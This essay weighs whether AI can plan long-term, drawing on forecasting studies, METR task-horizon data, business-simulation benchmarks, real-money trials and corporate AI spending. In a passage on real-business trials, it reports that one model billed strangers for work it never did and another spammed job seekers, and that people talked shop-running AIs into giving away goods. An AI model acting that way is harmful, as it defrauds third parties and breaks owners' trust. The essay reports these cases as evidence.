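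Tetlock also asked a few questions with much longer horizons, which researchers could fully score only in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for changes in national borders. Each forecast's score is the square of the gap between the probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

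| | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average error, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average error, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Extra error per year of distance | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |

Specialists were clearly better than others at forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes, where accuracy also fell two and a half times as fast. On both subjects, specialists beat a rule that gave every case the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Some foresight is therefore possible 25 years out, and knowledge can improve it, which counts against the strongest form of the view that the distant future is unpredictable.

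Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Only 15 participants across the two rounds counted as proliferation specialists, and the nuclear results depend on only India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters also answered quickly and might have done better with more time.

People making long-range forecasts tend to underestimate how risks add up. If a war has a 1% chance of starting each year, the chance that it starts within 25 years is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, but a hurried forecaster may write down something closer to 1%. A calculator is enough to correct this mistake, so general AI isn't needed for it.

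Older forecasts could provide more evidence, but Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are hard to score because they often concern technologies or measures that have since changed. One that is easy to check is a 1980 forecast that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when the real figure was about 6.1 billion. But a firm's rivals can follow a trend like this too.

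Knowing a subject well doesn't always make people better at forecasting it, even over a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

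### AI forecasters

AI has caught up with good human forecasters on short-range questions. The institute's ForecastBench compares the two on events such as elections and on data such as share prices. When *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced it, superforecasters had an average error of 0.096, against 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best AI model, even though that model had seen the crowd's forecasts on some questions. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July 2026.

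The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in difficulty between their questions and the newer ones. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, which isn't how they normally forecast. Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of old human forecasts because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. The gap has nearly closed there too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two margins were not statistically significant.

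But almost all these questions resolve within months. ForecastBench includes some with horizons of up to ten years, though Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

Some evidence hints that AI compares better with people on forecasts further ahead. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), some models beat prediction markets when an event was still some way off, but the markets overtook them as it approached because market prices reflected news faster. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared AI and human economic forecasts. On GDP growth two years ahead, the AI's average error was 0.6 percentage points and the human panel's was 0.9. However, any two-year forecast that could be scored in 2025 covers a period that may appear in the model's training data. On more recent data, which covered only the current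 year, the AI did better on unemployment and people did better on inflation.

Nobody knows whether this advantage would last to five or ten years. A ten-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2036, long after the model's owner has replaced it. Training a model only on text written before 2000 and asking it about 2010 would be a useful test if developers could keep later facts out of the training data. For now, a board that buys an AI strategist for its ten-year foresight has to assume that skill at three-month forecasts carries over to ten-year ones. Tetlock's results on borders and nuclear weapons suggest that whether it does depends heavily on the subject.

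### What the Swedish army's test shows about leaders

Barak and Edelman also argue that if long-term planning rewarded raw intelligence, leaders, who do such planning for a living, should be exceptionally intelligent. They cite a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, which rate cognitive ability on a nine-point scale.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
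|---|---:|---:|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |

The average chief executive of a large firm scored at about the 80th percentile on a bell curve, below the average doctor at about the 88th, but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman think this suggests that long-term leadership depends less on the kind of ability in which AI is likely to excel.

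The averages may instead reflect how people get these jobs. Medical schools select students largely on grades, which depend heavily on the abilities the army tests. Boards also look for other traits. Suppose a board gives equal weight to four unrelated traits, such as intelligence, persuasiveness, energy and calm under pressure, and hires someone who is two standard deviations above average overall. That person will be, on average, one standard deviation above average in intelligence, which is less than the Swedish doctors' 1.2, even though an extra point of intelligence is worth as much to the firm in this example as an extra point of any other trait.

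Another study of Swedish conscripts, by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, supports this explanation. It found that the typical chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of men on a combination of cognitive ability, other personal traits and height. But for every such chief executive, there were over a hundred male managers who ranked higher than that and never got such a job. Ability may help a candidate, but a great deal also depends on experience, ambition and luck.

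The scores also rise with the size of the firm, as does pay. Perhaps ability is worth more when a decision affects more people, or perhaps large firms have more candidates to choose from. To find out what ability is worth, researchers would have to compare similar firms that get more and less able leaders. Even then, they would learn little about an AI far outside the human range, since the army's scale stops at nine.

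### Preparation and adaptation in war and politics

Edward Miller's history *War Plan Orange* (1991) makes a strong case for long preparation. From the early twentieth century, American naval officers planned for a war against Japan. They expected Japan to seize American possessions in the western Pacific, and planned to fight back across the ocean from one island base to the next and then blockade Japan. Miller argues that the war of 1941–45 broadly followed this design. Planning ahead was important partly because warships take years to build. Congress authorised a huge expansion of the navy in the summer of 1940, over a year before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and many of the new aircraft carriers reached the Pacific in 1943 and 1944. If the United States had waited for the war to start before ordering them, quick thinking could not have made up for the delay.

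Even so, the planners got a lot wrong. They expected battleships to decide the war, and commanders had to learn to fight with carriers instead. The plan was useful because its general direction was right and the navy could change the rest.

Germany's attack on France in 1914 also followed years of planning, including detailed railway timetables. Germany meant to defeat France in about six weeks, but the attack failed at the Marne in September, and four years of war followed. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who had directed Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870–71, had warned that no plan of operations could extend with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The historian Lawrence Freedman argues similarly in *Strategy* (2013) that strategists do better to start from the problem in front of them and revise as opponents respond than to work backwards from a distant goal.

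Both sides can cite the war of October 1973. Egypt had rehearsed crossing the Suez Canal for years. Its engineers cut through Israel's sand ramparts with water pumps, and its infantry destroyed counterattacking tanks with portable missiles. Israel had not prepared for this, but its troops changed their tactics within days. On 14 October, Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the cover of their air-defence missiles and suffered heavy losses, and Israeli forces soon crossed the canal in the other direction. In *On Flexibility* (2011), the Israeli officer Meir Finkel uses Israel's recovery to argue that armies should invest in the ability to recover from surprise, because they can't reliably predict the next battlefield. A defender of planning could answer that Egypt lost its advantage when it departed from its plan. President Sadat ordered the 14 October advance to relieve pressure on Syria, over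 the objections of the army's chief of staff.

People can mistake a long political campaign for the execution of a long-term plan. American conservatives founded the Federalist Society, a network of lawyers and law students, in 1982. Forty years later, the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion with the votes of justices who had ties to the society. *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles, describes a series of experiments rather than a single long-term strategy. These included conservative law firms that achieved little but taught later organisers what to avoid. The movement had a steady aim and patient donors, but it worked out its methods along the way.

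A handful of cases can't show how often long plans succeed, because historians write more about spectacular successes and failures than about quietly shelved plans. But the cases do suggest when foresight is hard to replace. If something takes three years to build and the need for it will be obvious only one year ahead, as with a carrier fleet or a battery plant, a person or a machine has to decide before the need is obvious. This requires looking about three years ahead. A ten-year horizon helps only if the decision also depends on years four to ten.

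### Foresight, execution or adaptation

A ten-year plan could succeed because of good prediction, good daily management or quick corrections. Researchers have tested the last two in experiments, and both can bring large gains without much foresight.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. The consultants taught staff to record defects, maintain machines and keep track of stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, although none of these practices requires anyone to look years ahead. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues (2020) trained 116 Italian start-ups, teaching a random half to treat the business idea as a hypothesis, test it on customers and change it if the test failed. Those firms earned more revenue than the other half and were more likely to switch to a different idea.

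Strategic planning may help firms for similar reasons. George and colleagues found that planning was most strongly linked to performance when researchers measured performance by whether an organisation achieved its goals. They discuss one theory that clear goals help by showing employees what matters. If so, a plan could be useful even when its forecasts are poor.

Each explanation would lead the battery firm to buy something different. If the returns come from execution, it should buy agents that reliably complete long jobs, such as fitting out a factory, while the directors set the goals. If they come from adaptation, it should buy systems that can detect a fall in orders and propose a new production schedule within a day. An AI committed to a ten-year strategy might even be a disadvantage if it stuck to it after the market changed. The firm would have a reason to buy a long-term planner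 only if the returns come from foresight.

Execution and adaptation do better in the experiments partly because their benefits appear soon enough to measure. Nobody has run a fair trial of ten-year foresight, which would need many similar firms, randomly chosen strategists and at least a decade.

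## How well AI systems plan in open-ended tasks today

No AI system has run a company for ten years, so the evidence on how well AI plans comes from shorter tests. Researchers have measured the length of the technical jobs AI can finish, tested it on work that calls for judgement, and put it in charge of simulated and real businesses. AI has done best on the technical jobs and has had much more trouble making money from real customers.

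### How METR measures task length

To measure an AI model's time horizon, METR first times software engineers on tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task usually gets about four attempts, and METR averages the times of the engineers who succeed. AI models then try each task several times without help, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. If *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

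log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *α* is higher for more capable models and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

Suppose a model completes half of all two-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 1 to 1, and those odds halve each time the task length doubles. It will complete a third of four-hour tasks, two thirds of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours, but its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work should care more about the 80% horizon.

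GPT-4, from 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024. That January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

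METR's time-horizon estimates for the newest models are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task list in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%.

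*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR's data are therefore better evidence of rapid improvement in AI than of the length of task a particular model can complete.

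### A flat stretch in the curve

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. A model that let the relation between human time and difficulty bend predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's straight-line version did.

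The line is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

This affects older models most, because the best models' time horizons passed 30 minutes long ago. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's.

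Nguyen and Fithian's analysis raises more doubt about extending METR's chart into the future than about the trend so far. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond METR's longest tasks, which take a person about 30 hours. Horizons could rise sharply without much real progress if month-long tasks are little harder for AI than week-long ones, or stall while models continue to improve if they are far harder.

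Outside software, the time a task takes a person may not be a useful measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that this time predicted AI's success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR found the same for questions about videos. A task can take a person an hour because it is intricate or because it is tedious, and only intricacy is likely to make it hard for AI.

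### Why a long task horizon need not mean a long planning horizon

METR scores the work when the task ends. Suppose two models each build a booking system for a hotel, and both systems pass every check. One system will be easy to change next year, and the other will need a complete rewrite when the hotel opens a second branch. Both models get full marks, so the score doesn't reward planning a year ahead.

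To measure planning horizon, researchers would have to keep tasks the same length and vary how far into the future their consequences lie. For example, they could ask an AI to set a battery price for a customer who will buy once, and then for one who may come back every year for a decade. A person could do either job in an afternoon. If the AI chose as well as an expert in the first case but badly in the second, the cause would be poor foresight rather than an inability to work through long tasks. METR didn't design its tasks to make this comparison.

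### Work that needs judgement

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The outlet gives the earlier doubling time as four months, or eightfold growth a year. The early 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year is slightly faster, with a doubling every 3.6 months.

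The models were weaker on tasks where nobody could check the answer automatically. METR's staff didn't find the models' evaluation designs useful, and when METR had models score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. Newsroom America links this to reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

Judgement has still improved. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can be competent without adding anything to what METR already has. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish, and a doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal grades a year apart.

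Ordinary office work may also be harder for AI than METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon extrapolated from a model's benchmark scores was 33 times the one OpenAI observed and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes.

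A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every four months, they would reach the extrapolated level about 20 months late. Barak's "messiness tax" would similarly delay the use of AI without preventing it. But Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than forecast between June and October. If so, the delay would grow every month.

The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The higher figures are extrapolations, since METR did not test those models on tasks that long. Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be ahead of both companies. Employees may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower its measured success. Even so, one would expect a large gap if AI struggles most with work that has unclear goals and poor feedback.

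### A year of selling snacks

Running a business tests more than a long technical job does, because early mistakes reduce the money available later. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It must find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine and set prices, while demand changes with the season and the weather. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. If the model can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends.

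In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. A year in the simulation takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the best models worked as steadily at the end as at the beginning. They also got good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

This takes impressive stamina but little foresight. A manager who orders drinks needs to think about next week's weather and delivery times, and can repeat that calculation for a year without looking a year ahead.

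The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's score would take about 19 months to double, compared with four months for METR's time horizons. Exponential growth in task length therefore need not bring exponential growth in profit. Business ability may not be improving more slowly, though, since one vending machine can serve only so many customers.

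### Five hundred days as chief executive

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) sets a harder problem. An AI agent runs NovaMind, a fictional software company, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, using 34 software tools and a database of 19 tables. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales. Research takes days or weeks to finish, and competitors keep raising what customers expect.

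The researchers tested 16 models three times each. They also wrote a simple program that kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. The table shows this program and some of the models.

| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple program | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
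| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and none matched the simple program. The table shows each model's best run, so it overstates how well the models usually do. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

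The simple program won without forecasting anything, but it had a form of hindsight, because the researchers chose its settings by trying different combinations in the simulator and keeping the best. A real firm can't replay the same 500 days until it finds prices that work, and the models had to discover the market as they went along. The program's success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Barak and Edelman's view that sophisticated planning adds little. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a perfect manager could finish with about $2.2 billion, far more than the program or any of the models did.

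Some of the models did plan. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote notes about what they would do if sales fell or a competitor improved its product. Early in the simulation, they also forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three of the weakest models. This is some evidence that foresight and profit are correlated, but a more capable model is likely to be better at both forecasting and making money, and chief executives usually have to plan further ahead than four weeks.

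Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days. If distant consequences were the main difficulty, the models should have done better. Yet every model they tested in this version finished with less cash than it started with. The researchers conclude that most models coordinate decisions poorly even when the goal is near. However, the short version may be unfair, because a new company has to spend money on finding customers and has little time to earn it back.

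The set-up around a model affects its results too. In the main tests, the researchers cleared the model's record of its actions at the start of every simulated week and let it keep only its instructions and a file of its own notes. The model could carry a plan from one week to the next only by writing it down. When the researchers ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside their developers' coding products instead, the models took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. A low score can therefore reflect a poor set-up as well as poor planning, and a better set-up might raise profits without a new model.

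### What a simulated market leaves out

A capable model can learn a simulator's rules. In CEO-Bench, for example, customers subscribe when the product's quality exceeds the minimum they will accept at its price. Real customers may also leave because a friend recommended something else, or because a new law has made the product pointless. Simulations that use AI to play the other characters have a different weakness. Chen and colleagues point out that a supplier played by a language model, as in Vending-Bench, may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. *YC-Bench*, which simulates a year at a start-up, includes hostile clients and a growing payroll to make it less forgiving.

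The fixed end date also changes what counts as good planning. In its best run on CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 and still came second among the models. Only cash on day 500 counted, so the model gained nothing by keeping customers beyond that date. The owners of a real company would be very concerned if it had no customers, even if it had plenty of cash.

Neither simulation shows how the best models compare with good human managers. The first version of Vending-Bench, in 2025, included one person, who finished with $844, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200. But one person's first attempt at an unfamiliar game shows little about what an experienced shopkeeper could do. CEO-Bench's results include no human player. To test premise 2, researchers would also need to compare the models with a person who has a good AI adviser.

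### Real shops and real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, one of the first trials with real money, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but staff could talk it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. The shop lost money. In a later phase, Anthropic used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and the shop had far fewer loss-making weeks. The improvement came mostly from better execution, since nobody had asked the shopkeeper to plan further ahead.

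Real customers who want to cheat a machine can be more inventive than simulated ones. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock. The page mainly describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that was also losing money, with few customers and little they would want to buy.

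Starting with an existing product doesn't seem to solve the problem. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which the model took over a live iPhone app with 61 users. It improved the software, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It finished with 66 users, no new revenue and about $100 less in its accounts.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial with worse results. Seven models each got a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned anything. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them unwanted emails. Almost every model was inactive for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours straight. The models spent about $360 on purchases and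 used about $2,800 worth of computing.

False invoices show a failing other than poor foresight. A human manager would expect complaints within days and a prosecution soon after, so even a manager that plans only a short way ahead should avoid them if it cares about those consequences. An owner who couldn't rely on an AI manager to do so would have to pay someone to supervise it, which would use up part of any saving from replacing the staff.

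### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, used the strongest public models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and ran five businesses. Faisal (2026) describes the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and no human help. The models could not send unsolicited messages. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

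| Model | Average loss per business | Total sales |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total before computing costs, so leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. Astra came first because it did very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing buyers.

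Fable did much more business. It sold energy-code reports to builders and printed programmes for funerals, and took in about $698 in total. Its funeral business had the highest revenue of all the businesses and the largest loss, $503. Results from a short trial can understate the value of investment, because a firm that spends heavily in its first three days to attract customers looks worse than an idle one, even if those customers would have returned for years.

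In Faisal's rough comparison, about 1.7% of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, while 4% is typical for businesses that people run. At 4%, and with the same average sale, Fable's five businesses would have taken in about $1,640. They would still have lost roughly $70 after costs of about $1,710, plus whatever it took to fill the extra orders. Many human founders would also fail to make a profit by the fourth day. These models could not make money quickly under the trial's rules, but the trial doesn't show that human founders could have.

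Three days is far too short to test strategy. The trial couldn't show whether Fable's businesses would gain repeat customers, or whether Astra would have started selling once it had found a better idea. With only five businesses per model, one bad week of advertising could also change the ranking. And the trial ran just before Christmas, when a business offering visits from Santa has better prospects than at other times of year.

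### A reason to wait or a reason to invest

These results give companies a good reason to wait before letting AI run a business alone. An AI-run competitor that sells nothing or bills strangers for work it never did is no threat to a firm with human managers. On this reading, premise 2 is currently false for the whole job of running a business, even if AI is good at parts of it.

An investor might draw the opposite conclusion. According to Faisal, Andon Labs thinks the models are getting close to running a profitable business. Fable 5's best 500 days in CEO-Bench used $265 of computing, far less than a chief executive's pay. Once an AI could reliably turn a small profit, its owner could open thousands of similar businesses without hiring thousands of managers. Going from a $200 loss to a $200 profit might then be worth more than all the earlier progress, and it would make sense to fund that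 work in advance.

But rivals could buy the same AI. Andon Labs also runs a version of Vending-Bench in which several models run vending machines at the same location, which leads to price wars. If every shopkeeper could rent an equally good AI manager, customers might get most of the benefit through lower prices. The developer would still collect fees, which could attract investment in AI even if the businesses using it gained no lasting advantage.

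Neither reading gives much reason to favour long-term planners in particular. The clearest failures in the real trials were giving away stock, misreading a delivery rule and failing to turn clicks into sales. An agent that looked a few weeks ahead could avoid all of them. To find out whether longer foresight is worth paying for, researchers could have AI managers, and human managers with AI advisers, run the same simulated companies for 50, 500 and 5,000 days. If the AI managers' lead grew with the length of the simulation, the battery firm would have a reason to hand over its ten-year strategy. If the lead stayed the same, it could buy a better operations manager and leave the strategy to its directors.

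## What companies are paying AI to do

Companies already spend huge sums on AI, but few seem to be buying it for long-term planning. At Anthropic, whose accounts and usage studies are unusually detailed, most of the growth has come from customers using its AI to write software. However, spending only shows demand for products that exist, and a battery firm, for example, can't yet buy an AI that reliably plans ten years ahead.

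Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue grew by about 47% from the previous quarter, compared with about 144% the quarter before. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. These figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the company expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion for computing on top of the $895.4 billion in commitments.

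Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. But the same chips can run an agent that fixes software or one that plans a company's next decade, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of agent the buyers expect to use.

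### Code first, strategy last

In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest cause of the company's growth. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* also credits business demand for coding for the company's growth.

Anthropic's usage studies show a similar pattern. They cover Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and its API, which lets businesses build Claude into their own software. Coding was the most common use on Claude.ai in February, at 35%, and was moving to the API, according to The Decoder. An earlier study put coding at about 44% of API traffic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Business use is also concentrated in a few tasks, with the ten most common making up 32% of business API traffic in November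 2025, up from 28% in Anthropic's previous report. Traffic is only a rough guide to revenue, because one long coding job can cost as much as thousands of short chats.

A McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026 gives a clearer view of other kinds of work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% said their organisations were using agents at scale in IT, the highest share for any department. The share was 11% in knowledge management, which includes finding and organising a company's documents, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which presents the full results, puts strategy and corporate finance at no more than 7%.

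McKinsey's survey puts most customer service under service operations, where 38% of respondents whose organisations used AI said it had lowered the department's costs over the past year. An AI service agent gets feedback quickly, because a customer either accepts the refund or asks for a person. The survey's closest category to research is product and service development, where 36% of respondents whose organisations used AI said it had raised revenue.

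About a third of those using AI in strategy and corporate finance also reported lower costs. But these departments prepare budgets and quarterly forecasts as well as long-term plans, so AI could save them money by drafting next year's budget faster, without doing any long-term planning. Half of the respondents who used AI at work said it helped them make better decisions, which is a better sign of demand for strategic help. In these cases AI is probably acting as an adviser, as Karnofsky and Drexler proposed.

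The small share for strategy could mean that firms don't want AI strategists, or that they tried the available ones and found them poor. The losses in trials of AI-run businesses make the second explanation plausible. A firm that found a good AI strategist might also keep it secret, since its rivals could buy the same model.

### How much freedom agents get

Anthropic divides conversations into augmentation, in which a person and Claude work on something together, and automation, in which the person hands over the whole task. On Claude.ai in November 2025, 52% of conversations were augmentation and 45% were automation. By February, augmentation was at 53%, according to PPC Land.

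Businesses using the API hand over much more work to AI. In the earlier study that eWeek describes, nearly eight in ten of their interactions were automated. That share had fallen sharply by February, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic (2026) also found slightly more augmentation in API traffic. The figures therefore don't show a steady move towards independent agents.

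Automated work can also leave an AI with almost nothing to decide. A firm might have Claude copy the totals from 10,000 invoices into a spreadsheet overnight, with nobody approving each step.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, measured more directly how often people approve an agent's actions. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching for trouble.

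In the same study, 73% of the actions that agents took through the API appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An irreversible action could be as minor as emailing a customer. Claude classified the actions, so the figures may contain errors. But they suggest that businesses rarely let agents make the decisions where foresight is most useful, such as signing a ten-year lease.

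Larger companies are quickly expanding their use of agents. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were using agents at scale, up from 27% a year earlier. The share for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The companies that reported the largest gains from AI were also more likely than others to have decided when a person must check its output. This group had only 92 respondents, and good management may explain both the gains and the rules for checking. Still, the finding is some evidence against the idea that firms must remove people to profit from AI.

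### Busy workers and flat profits

Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. Yet 80% of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive.

Both findings can be true. Suppose AI saves each of a firm's 100 accountants four hours a week. If they use the time to produce more detailed reports that nobody reads, profit won't change. If the firm employs ten fewer accountants, its costs fall, but price competition may force it to pass the saving on to customers. The firm must also pay for the AI, and a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of it.

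McKinsey's figures are managers' estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on how to get more from AI. Managers have also been too confident before. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Still, 60% expect to invest more in AI over the next year. Even if that includes every organisation that has seen a gain in profit, another 23% plan to spend more without having seen one.

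### AI research, where the reward is most concentrated

AI companies have more to gain than almost anyone else from automating their own research, some of which is open-ended. An AI that helps a law firm draft contracts saves that firm some money, but one that helps Anthropic invent a better training method improves the product Anthropic sells to every customer, and the improved model can then help find the next method.

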